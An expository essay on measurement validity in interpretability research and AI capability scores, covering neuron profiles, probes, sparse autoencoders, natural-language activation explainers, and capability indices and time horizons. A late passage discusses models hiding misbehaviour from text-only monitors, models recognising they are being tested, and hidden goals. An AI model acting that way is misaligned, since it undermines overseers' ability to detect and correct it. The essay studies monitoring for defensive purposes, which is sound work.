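An engineer could rewrite a network in countless ways, but training produced only one version, and its coordinates may be special. One good reason to expect this of neurons is that ReLU and SiLU act on each neuron separately, so *GaugeQuant* can't fully merge a rotation of neurons into the weights as it does for attention values. The training algorithm can also depend on the coordinates. AdamW, a standard choice, keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight, and Sweeney shows algebraically that a general rotation would scramble these averages. A rotated copy of a model would give the same answers but could learn differently if training continued.

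Training can even fix a unit. Many engineers use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours the scaling with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the small ReLU unit, the squares of the incoming weights, including the constant, add up to 0.62, and those of the outgoing weights add up to 0.16. Rescaling by c changes the total to 0.62c² + 0.16/c², which is smallest when c is about 0.71. The activation would then be 0.36 instead of 0.5 or 5. Theiss and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest weights in this way can single out one pattern of similarities, in which each feature's weight reflects its contribution to the output. Their proof covers one hidden layer and requires conditions that not every network meets, and ordinary training may not reach the minimum.

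Whether neurons are also meaningful is a separate question, and several researchers argued in 2026 that they are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the share depends on what counts as one job.

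In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if researchers classify it by the prompts that activate it, but only one if they classify it by its output. The share of neurons with a single function therefore depends on how researchers define a function, which is another case of definitional uncertainty.

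It is easier to check whether neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested whether a model's predictions depend mostly on a few neurons. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

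*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single token in the largest model therefore means accounting for about twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest.

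"Weakest" also needs a definition. If researchers rank neurons by raw activation, rescaling SwiGLU neurons changes which ones they remove, so the rise in loss can differ between two models with identical behaviour. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector avoids this, because rescaling multiplies the activation by c and divides the weight vector by c.

If Cammarata and the others are right, researchers can set aside rotations of the neurons and treat each one as a definite thing with a describable role, which makes classification much easier. The activations still have no common unit, though, and in a SwiGLU model even the sign of a pole is a matter of convention. The labels also don't carry over to a model trained separately. Sweeney found that 96% to 100% of residual coordinates kept their places when developers trained a model further from the same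 starting point. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which came from separate training runs, only 28 of 896 coordinates had a stable partner.

Within one model, some statements about amounts stay true when the network is redescribed. When the activation of the "John" neuron doubles, it adds twice as much of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever unit the activation is measured in. But it doesn't follow that the model assigns twice the probability to John as the answer.

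## Can a reading of a model's activations be made into a measurement?

The activation of the "John" neuron changes from prompt to prompt, so to report how a neuron responds to a concept, researchers have to choose prompts and average over them. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) treats the choice of prompts as part of the measurement. Some researchers write a few prompts by hand, which fixes the context around the concept without recording it. Others collect real passages that contain the concept, but can't say what else the passages have in common.

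Wilam counts a reading of neurons as a measurement only if the researcher states four things:

- the population of prompts that the reading covers;
- a unit of noise, which is how far the reading moves when someone draws new prompts from the same population;
- evidence, from checks run in advance, that the numbers come from the model's response and not just from the prompts or the arithmetic;
- for comparisons between stages of training, the smallest change that the reading can resolve.

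Most of these requirements are standard in metrology: a defined measurand, an uncertainty, a validated instrument and a resolution. Traceability is not on the list because there is no reference standard for calibrating readings of activations.

### From a loop to a number

Wilam tried the method on OpenCoder-1.5B, an open language model for programming that has 147,456 neurons. The concepts were Python constructs, such as loops, conditions and built-in functions. Wilam listed 206 of them, generated prompts for 188, and kept the 169 that began with the same token in at least 80% of their prompts.

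In Python, the word "for" usually begins a loop, a set of instructions that the computer repeats for each item in a list. To find the neurons that respond to loops, Wilam's program generated three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains loops. Their names, length, nesting and neighbouring statements vary at the rates Wilam counted in 253,398 public Python files.
- Set B contains the word "for" where it doesn't begin a loop, mostly in comments, text strings and names.
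- Set C contains ordinary code, generated with no particular construct in mind.

Subtracting a neuron's average activation in set B from its average in set A leaves its response to loops, over and above its response to the word. Set C supplies the unit, which is the neuron's own standard deviation on ordinary code, σ₀. If all the prompts fall in one kind of position, the neuron's entry in the profile is

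(mean in A − mean in B) / σ₀.

Suppose a neuron's average activation at the word "for" is 1.7 in set A and 0.5 in set B, and its σ₀ is 0.6. Its entry is (1.7 − 0.5)/0.6 = 2, so its average response to loops is two of its ordinary spreads higher than its average response to the word alone. Rescaling the neuron does not change this entry, or any activation divided by its own spread.

A neuron's activation may vary widely at keywords and hardly at all at line breaks, so Wilam calculates σ₀ separately for four classes of token in each fifth of the prompt, which makes 20 kinds of position. Wilam then converts each activation with the σ₀ for its kind of position before averaging. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries the carriers of a construct, and with coarser divisions typically only 73% to 87% of the carriers stay the same.

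### Drawing the prompts twice

Wilam built the prompts for each construct from eight basic shapes, or cores. For a loop, the core specifies such things as what the loop runs over and how many statements it contains, and the program fills in the rest at random. Two complete batteries of prompts, the twins, use the same cores in different surroundings. Each gives a profile, and the distance between the two profiles is

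d = √(2(1 − cos)),

where cos is their cosine similarity. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of entries after scaling each to length 1. For loops at the end of pretraining, the cosine is 0.984, so d = √0.032, or about 0.18. That distance is one twin unit for loops, and a profile 0.42 away would differ by 2.3 twin units.

The twins also show how closely two sets of carriers can be expected to agree. Their carriers for loops overlap by 87%, or about 6,400 of 7,373 neurons, whereas two random sets of that size would overlap by 5%, or about 370. Python programmers also use "for" in comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. The carriers for this use overlap with those for loops by 25% to 27%, or about 1,900 neurons. Judging whether that is a lot requires the other two figures. The two uses of "for" share far more neurons than chance would produce, but far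 fewer than two readings of the same use.

Before reading a model, Wilam runs nine checks.

| Check | Question | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Twin agreement | Do two draws of prompts give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts are enough? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
| Length | Do longer prompts change the profile? | Yes, for eight kinds of statement, including loops |
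| Re-weighting | Does a different mixture of surroundings change it? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 twin units |
| Calibration | Are the error intervals wide enough? | Typically, but too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Companions | Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring statements? | No, for all eight constructs that this applies to |
| Shuffled labels | How large a profile remains after shuffling A and B? | Less than a tenth of the real one |
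| Split halves | How large a profile do two halves of one set give? | Less than a tenth of the real one |
| Floor on the spread | Does the minimum allowed σ₀ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 twin units |

Of the nine checks, only the shuffled-label and split-half tests can rule out a reading. Wilam ran both on 31 constructs, and the typical real profile was more than ten times as large as the 95th percentile of the artificial ones. A reading can't fail the other seven checks, and Wilam reports their results as limits on what can be concluded from the reading.

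That seems lenient for the companion check, because the design did set a limit on how much the share of prompts with a given neighbouring statement could differ between sets A and B. The limit was 0.15, but the largest difference for the eight constructs ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. A neuron that seems to respond to loops may therefore be responding partly to the statements that usually come with them. When Wilam corrected the imbalance, the loop's profile moved by almost 3 twin units, and the profile of the "with" statement moved by 5.5.

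The re-weighting result affects nearly every construct. If the mixture of surroundings matters more than the noise, the response to loops "in general" has no definite value, just as a steel rod has no definite length until someone specifies a temperature. But because Wilam logged every random choice, a researcher can correct for this by recalculating the profile for another mixture without running the model again.

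### A unit that shrinks

Wilam read the profiles at 59 stages of training and in two untrained copies with random weights. The norm in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and measures the overall size of the response to loops. The raw norm uses differences in activation before division by σ₀.

| Training so far (billions of tokens) | Raw norm | Norm in units of σ₀ | Cosine between twins |
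|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7 | 30.2 | 0.427 |
| 4.19 | 184.5 | 239.6 | 0.991 |
| 83.9 | 143.0 | 270.9 | 0.984 |
| 2,034 | 96.0 | 251.5 | 0.984 |

Between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens, the response to loops fell by 48% when measured in raw activations but rose by 5% when measured relative to the neurons' ordinary spread. Wilam explains that this spread shrinks during training, which makes the same response look larger. The paper therefore uses raw activations to measure the size of a response.

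However, the unit of a raw activation is arbitrary, and training can change it too. Until someone multiplies each entry by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, the falling norm doesn't show that the response to loops became weaker.

Another of Wilam's experiments gives a reason for doubt. For 16 constructs whose grammar dictates the next token, Wilam set the carriers to zero and compared the model's loss on that token with its loss after removing the same number of random neurons. The median extra loss from removing the carriers grew from 0.06 to 0.40 nats between the same two stages. An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about a third. So the predictions came to depend more on the carriers, even though the raw norm fell for 148 of the 169 constructs.

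The removal experiment is also the best evidence that the profiles identify neurons the model uses, although the evidence is stronger for the constructs as a group than for single constructs. At the end of pretraining, removing a construct's carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets for only eight of the 16 constructs. Removing carriers chosen without separating the kinds of position did even more damage, 0.73 nats. Wilam expected this, because separating the kinds of position leaves out neurons whose activations are large only because of the position in the prompt, and removing neurons with large activations does the most damage.

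The estimate of the smallest resolvable change also covers only the loop shapes tested. Over the first 1,000 training steps that Wilam compared, the typical profile moved by 8.56 twin units, and even late in training nearly every step exceeded one unit. Wilam concludes that the spacing of the saved models limits the dating of a change more than noise does. But the twins share the same eight cores, out of 1,280 possible ones for loops, so one twin unit leaves out the variation that other loop shapes would add. Wilam resamples the cores to calculate error intervals for this reason. A change of several twin units shows only that the response to these eight shapes changed.

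An entry in the profile is a respectable measurement by the standards of metrology. The measurand has an explicit definition, other people can repeat the reading with the published prompts, and part of the uncertainty is known. It's meaningful to say that a neuron responds twice as strongly to one construct as to another, because rescaling the neuron doesn't change that ratio. The sign of the response is a convention because OpenCoder uses SwiGLU neurons, so a list of carriers stays the same under every permitted change only if "largest" ignores the sign.

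The case for calling the norm a measurement is weaker. Squaring 147,456 entries and adding them up produces a number, but none of the nine checks tests whether a model's representation of loops comes in amounts. A modest start would be to rank the constructs by how much damage removing their carriers does, and see whether the norms give the same order.

Wilam also lists what nobody has measured. Public Python files may differ from the model's training data, which covered 607 programming languages, and generated prompts may differ from real code. The readings come from one token in each short prompt and cover only neurons, leaving attention and the residual stream unexplored. No one has yet repeated the work on a second model.

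### Probes and what the model uses

Researchers more often read activations with a probe. Wilam trained linear probes to tell set A from set B, and their median accuracy was 99.8% at the first trained stage and 99.9% at the last. Accuracy that is close to 100% at every stage can't show how a construct develops. Probes on the untrained network's neurons reached a median of 80%. Without that baseline, someone who reported 80% for a trained network might credit training with a separation that random weights already provide.

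In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to address a related problem. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label, trained a probe to predict it, and subtracted the accuracy on these labels from the accuracy on the real task, such as naming parts of speech. A probe that learns the random labels well is probably memorising words, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Wilam's set B serves a similar purpose by removing whatever the word alone can account for. The online guide *Measurement Validity*, last updated in May 2026, requires comparisons with random vectors and with an untrained model, and calls missing baselines the field's most consistent failure.

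A control task can show that a probe reads something the model computed, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a hallway thermometer measures the temperature correctly even if the heating runs on a timer. An accurate reading is enough for some purposes, but researchers who want to explain or change a model's behaviour need to know what causes it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to give wrong answers and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

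Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed its answer for 6%, and removing 16 random features changed it for 1%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

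Their first ranking also ignored how active each feature was. When they used the probe together with the features' activity, the 16 features they chose changed 17.6% of the answers. So the experiment shows that the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what a model uses, and that someone has to intervene to find out. It doesn't show that probes are useless for that purpose.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that no amount of passive observation removes this need in general. Two features, a and b, can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose they have equal activations on every prompt tried so far. The formulas 2a, 2b and 5b − 3a give the same output on all those prompts. If both features are at 1 and a researcher sets a to 0, the output falls by 2 under the first formula, stays the same under the second and rises by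 3 under the third. The observations therefore don't determine the size or direction of the effect of changing a.

With a language model, researchers can compute the missing information by calculating the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in every direction. Guo and colleagues removed single features from four models. In the cases where the output changed, predictions from gradients had the sign of the change right 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions from probes were right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. One likely reason is that the probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change when a feature was active only earlier in the prompt.

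### Clean numbers from faulty instruments

An experiment can include a comparison with chance and still mislead. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six cases from one research programme on refusal and moral judgement in which a faulty instrument gave a plausible number.

One instrument tested whether a direction in a model's activations lies within a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions that separate kinds of moral text. The result is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for one at right angles to it. A low result for the direction associated with refusing a request would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality.

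Reblitz-Richardson then tested the instrument on directions constructed to be moral. At the token where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct settles whether to refuse, these scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score on another direction therefore doesn't show that it isn't moral.

The cause was the small number of dimensions in use at that token. Reblitz-Richardson estimates this number with the participation ratio,

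PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their main directions. Ten equal variances give a PR of 10, and the PR falls towards 1 as a single direction comes to dominate. At this token it was 14.7. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction typically scores about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 against a three-dimensional subspace, which is about what the moral directions scored.

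In Qwen2.5-7B the comparison with chance failed for a different reason. One coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance of the activations, so random directions with the same statistics nearly all pointed along it. Their scores reached 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, so no real direction could score much higher. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, much as Wilam does with neurons, raised the PR from 1.0 to 39.

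The other cases include a calculation that ignored a normalisation step and overstated the contribution of attention heads about threefold, and a test that looked for changes in an outcome already at its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson recommends trying an instrument on cases with known answers, confirming it under an independent condition, calculating in advance whether an experiment can detect the expected effect, and stating how deep in the network a reading was taken relative to the point where the model commits to an answer. These habits are sensible in any laboratory, but the evidence for the individual failures is limited, because it comes from one programme and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models.

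### Autoencoders and their labels

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder must evaluate this second trained network as well as the model. Nobody knows a language model's true features in advance, so they rely on indirect tests, and many use the collection called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five scores before a researcher can trust the difference.

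The most reliable test uses simple probes trained on the features for 113 classification tasks. Its scores were around 0.8, and differences above 0.01 were trustworthy. Another test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether performance drops more for that category's probe than for the others. In one setting, its average score was 0.094 and the smallest trustworthy difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the score.

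Averaging can remove noise, but Chanin also found tests that ranked autoencoders wrongly. In some settings, targeted probe perturbation and a test of removing spurious correlations gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin then compared four variants of one design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, which isn't why researchers use autoencoders.

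Matching features by direction can also mislead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when a feature is active, and a decoder, which gives the feature its direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small artificial network with 22 known, well-represented features. In a poorly trained autoencoder, all 22 had a close match among the decoder's directions, but 17 of the matches never became active when the real feature was present. In a well-trained one, two of the 22 matches failed this way. Some pairs of features pointed in exactly opposite directions, and a researcher could steer the network with a match that was useless for detecting the feature. Bal found the same fault in one of seven matched features in GPT-2, a sample too small to estimate how common it is in real models.

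Features also need names. Usually one language model writes a description from examples of text where the feature is active, and another scores the description by using it to predict the activity on new text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how consistent these scores are with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within features)].

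An ICC of 1 means all the variation comes from lasting differences between features, and 0 means none of it does. They tested four kinds of score on two models. For "simulation", in which the scoring model predicts the activation at every token, rewording the description made little difference: the ICC was 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other. But with a new random draw of example texts, the ICC was slightly below zero on both. The ten best-described features in one draw were about as likely to be in the next draw's top ten as features picked at random.

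On the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores changed much less, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. A low ICC can also arise when features hardly differ in how well people can describe them, but in that case they shouldn't be ranked either. *Measurement Validity* sets 0.7 as the minimum reliability and describes anything lower as more noise than signal. Strictly, noise outweighs signal only below 0.5, but the highest ICC for redrawn examples was 0.35, which fails both standards.

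Different collections of text also gave low ICCs. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, because a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on code. But that doesn't explain why two general collections of web text also disagreed.

### Activations put into words

Some newer tools describe an activation in a few phrases of English instead of listing features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system made of two adapted copies of a language model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't explicitly reward true explanations.

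Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score has a basic limitation, which is that it doesn't measure whether a description is true. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs at words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the part about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation, whether or not the claim was true.

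An experiment by Fraser-Taliente's team supports this. They deleted single claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that a test of closeness would produce this order, while a test of truth would treat both kinds of false claim alike. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

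A description that only identifies an activation is a nominal label, like the number on a footballer's shirt. Such labels can be useful, and researchers can check some descriptions by other means. In one case, the verbalizer's description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This intervention, not the reconstruction score, showed that the word had picked out something that influenced the rhyme.

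Such checks are hardest in the cases where people most want to use the tool, such as finding out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente's team tested this in Claude by varying how realistic the prompts were, and the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that any internal state that tracks artificial wording or formatting would have changed in the same way, even if it were not a belief about being tested.

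Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, turn activations into words without a verbalizer. The lens uses a fixed calculation for each layer, based on gradients averaged over many positions in text. In an informal report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it, mainly by grouping the activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model uses to reach an answer. Discarding groups also changes the population being averaged, which Wilam would want the researchers to declare.

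Anthropic has practical reasons for using these tools before anyone settles what they measure. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the company's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss misbehaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

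A monitor only has to sort activity into harmless and suspicious, so it can work without a unit of measurement. But its developers need to know how often it misses real cases and raises false alarms. To estimate that, they need examples of hidden misbehaviour that they have confirmed in some other way. Šekrst and Geld note that the only such examples for hidden goals come from models that researchers deliberately trained to have them.

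## Do AI capabilities have an order and a unit?

Most people who test AI systems want to know what a model can do, so they give it tasks and count its successes. The count is on an absolute scale, but claims about capability require more than a count. One model can be "more capable" than another only if capabilities have an order, and capabilities can improve "twice as fast" as last year only if researchers can also compare the distances between them.

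### The model or the model with its tools

To fix a fault in a large program, a language model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* explains that tests of such work score the model and scaffold together, for example Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-Agent. The score therefore partly measures the scaffold's search strategy and error recovery, even if a researcher credits all of it to the model.

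Plain question-and-answer tests have a milder form of the problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that rerunning a model can shift its score by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the harness, the software that runs the test, can shift it by more than 5. The coding benchmark BigCodeBench has two versions with the same problems but different prompt formats, and the same model gets different scores on them.

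Suppose model P solves 60 of 100 tasks and model Q solves 50 with a simple scaffold, but P solves 65 and Q solves 75 with a more elaborate one. The order of the models depends on the scaffold, which violates independence, the first condition of conjoint measurement. The results rank the four combinations of model and scaffold, but not the models themselves. If P had solved more tasks than Q with both scaffolds, a researcher could also have ranked the models, at least for those scaffolds.

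Someone worried about misuse may instead want to measure the most that a model can do with any scaffold. Tests give only a lower bound on this, since somebody may later write a better scaffold.

### Three models and no winner

Even when researchers agree on the system, its scores may not produce an order. Take three models and three tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
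| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, are tested on three tasks. A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. If "more capable" means better on most tasks, the ordering violates weak order, the first axiom for rods. A capability number φ would have to satisfy φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A), which is impossible.

Averaging hides the cycle, because all three models average 2. The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If task 1 counts double, the totals are 9, 8 and 7, and A ranks first. Doubling task 2 instead puts B first, and doubling task 3 puts C first.

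Some leaderboards use head-to-head comparisons instead, often with the Bradley–Terry model, from which chess's Elo ratings derive. The model assigns each competitor a strength, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that this gives a ratio scale for the odds of winning, since doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. But the model can't represent a cycle. In the table, A's odds against B on a random task are 2 to 1, and so are B's against C. The model would therefore require A's odds against C to be 4 to 1, but they are actually 1 to 2.

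One alternative is to call one model more capable than another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking, like the two elderly people who had lost different capacities. The order is always consistent, but even on a long list of tasks, two models can't be ranked if the one that is otherwise better does worse on a single task.

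Another option is to give each model several numbers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. In the subsets of the data with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

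So AI capabilities are much less scattered than 133 separate abilities would be. That doesn't rule out cycles, because the table includes models of very different strength, and the small remainder could still change the order of models close in strength. Each model's two numbers aren't natural units, because any invertible linear change to them leaves the predictions the same if each benchmark's two numbers change to match, as with a network's hidden vectors.

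### An index with a chosen zero

The research institute Epoch AI reduces capability to one number in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope, which is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The logistic function σ turns log-odds into a share between 0 and 1. This is the Rasch model with a slope added and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

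The formula fixes neither a zero nor a unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit is the gain in capability that takes a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande, or from 73% to 88%.

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The ratio of GPT-5's number to GPT-4's is meaningless because it depends on where the zero is set. It is 1.7 here, but it would be 2.75 if the zero were set at a benchmark that now has a difficulty of 1. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is about five times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o wherever the zero is set, so that comparison is meaningful if the index is an interval scale.

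Lewis argues that it isn't, because the distances between models come from the logistic curve σ. The formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as equal steps only because it uses that curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data as well while spacing the models differently, and if each benchmark may have its own curve, only the order of the models is left. Lewis grants that changing the curve leaves the broad picture much the same, and that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. But ranks are a poor measure of progress, because a company could create an apparent burst of progress by releasing one improvement as a hundred small ones.

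This is Michell's complaint about psychometrics, and the slopes make it harder to answer for the index than for the Rasch model. Suppose one benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 3. A model with capability 0 scores 50% on the first and 18% on the second. A model with capability 1 scores 73% and 82%. The second benchmark is harder for the weaker model and easier for the stronger one, so independence fails. Even data that fitted the formula perfectly would therefore not support an additive conjoint scale. The equal intervals depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching.

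Ho and colleagues mention a fault in the index that can affect the order of models as well as the distances between them. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the index gives it about double the weight, although no question or answer has changed. Suppose two models tie because one is better at coding by as much as the other is better at mathematics. Splitting the coding benchmark would probably put the model that is better at coding ahead. Ho and colleagues think the solution is to fit the statistical model to individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only average scores.

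They also acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on a software benchmark than their formula predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better.

### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The measure doesn't include how long the model itself takes.

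This is derived measurement in Campbell's sense, and it depends on a relation between human time and a model's success. METR's original method fits

log [p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

for each model, where p is its chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. At 50% the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 9 minutes, so anyone who quotes a horizon has to give the success rate too.

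*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in 2025. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were still rising fast but becoming harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

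Whether "it doubled" means anything depends on the scale:

| Number | Is "it doubled" meaningful? | What the doubling leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved of a stated set of tasks | Yes | Whether ability doubled |
| Bradley–Terry strength | Yes, if the model fits | Whether anything but the odds of winning doubled |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No, since its zero is a convention | |
| Time horizon | Yes, in human working time | Whether each doubling is an equal step in difficulty |

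The same progress can look different on the last two scales. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon is roughly exp(3.69 C − 4.58), where C is capability on their scale. Each gain of about 0.19 in C doubles the horizon, so a steady rise in C corresponds to exponential growth in hours.

Lewis argues that if capability were proportional to the horizon itself, the increase from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, since the gain of 426 minutes is more than 293. Most people would reject this conclusion, and Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. The logarithm of the horizon would then track ability more closely, but no measurement has established that this is the right correction.

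Equal ratios of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs and 228 software tasks, and let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI succeeds almost as often on half-hour tasks as on two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale assumes a logistic curve, but the small drop in success rates is visible without that assumption.

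Giving the human times in minutes makes them look more reliable than they are. METR usually had about four people attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. The times are least reliable for long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

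*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense for a ratio scale, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor only changes the unit. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look too short and the trend too slow, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

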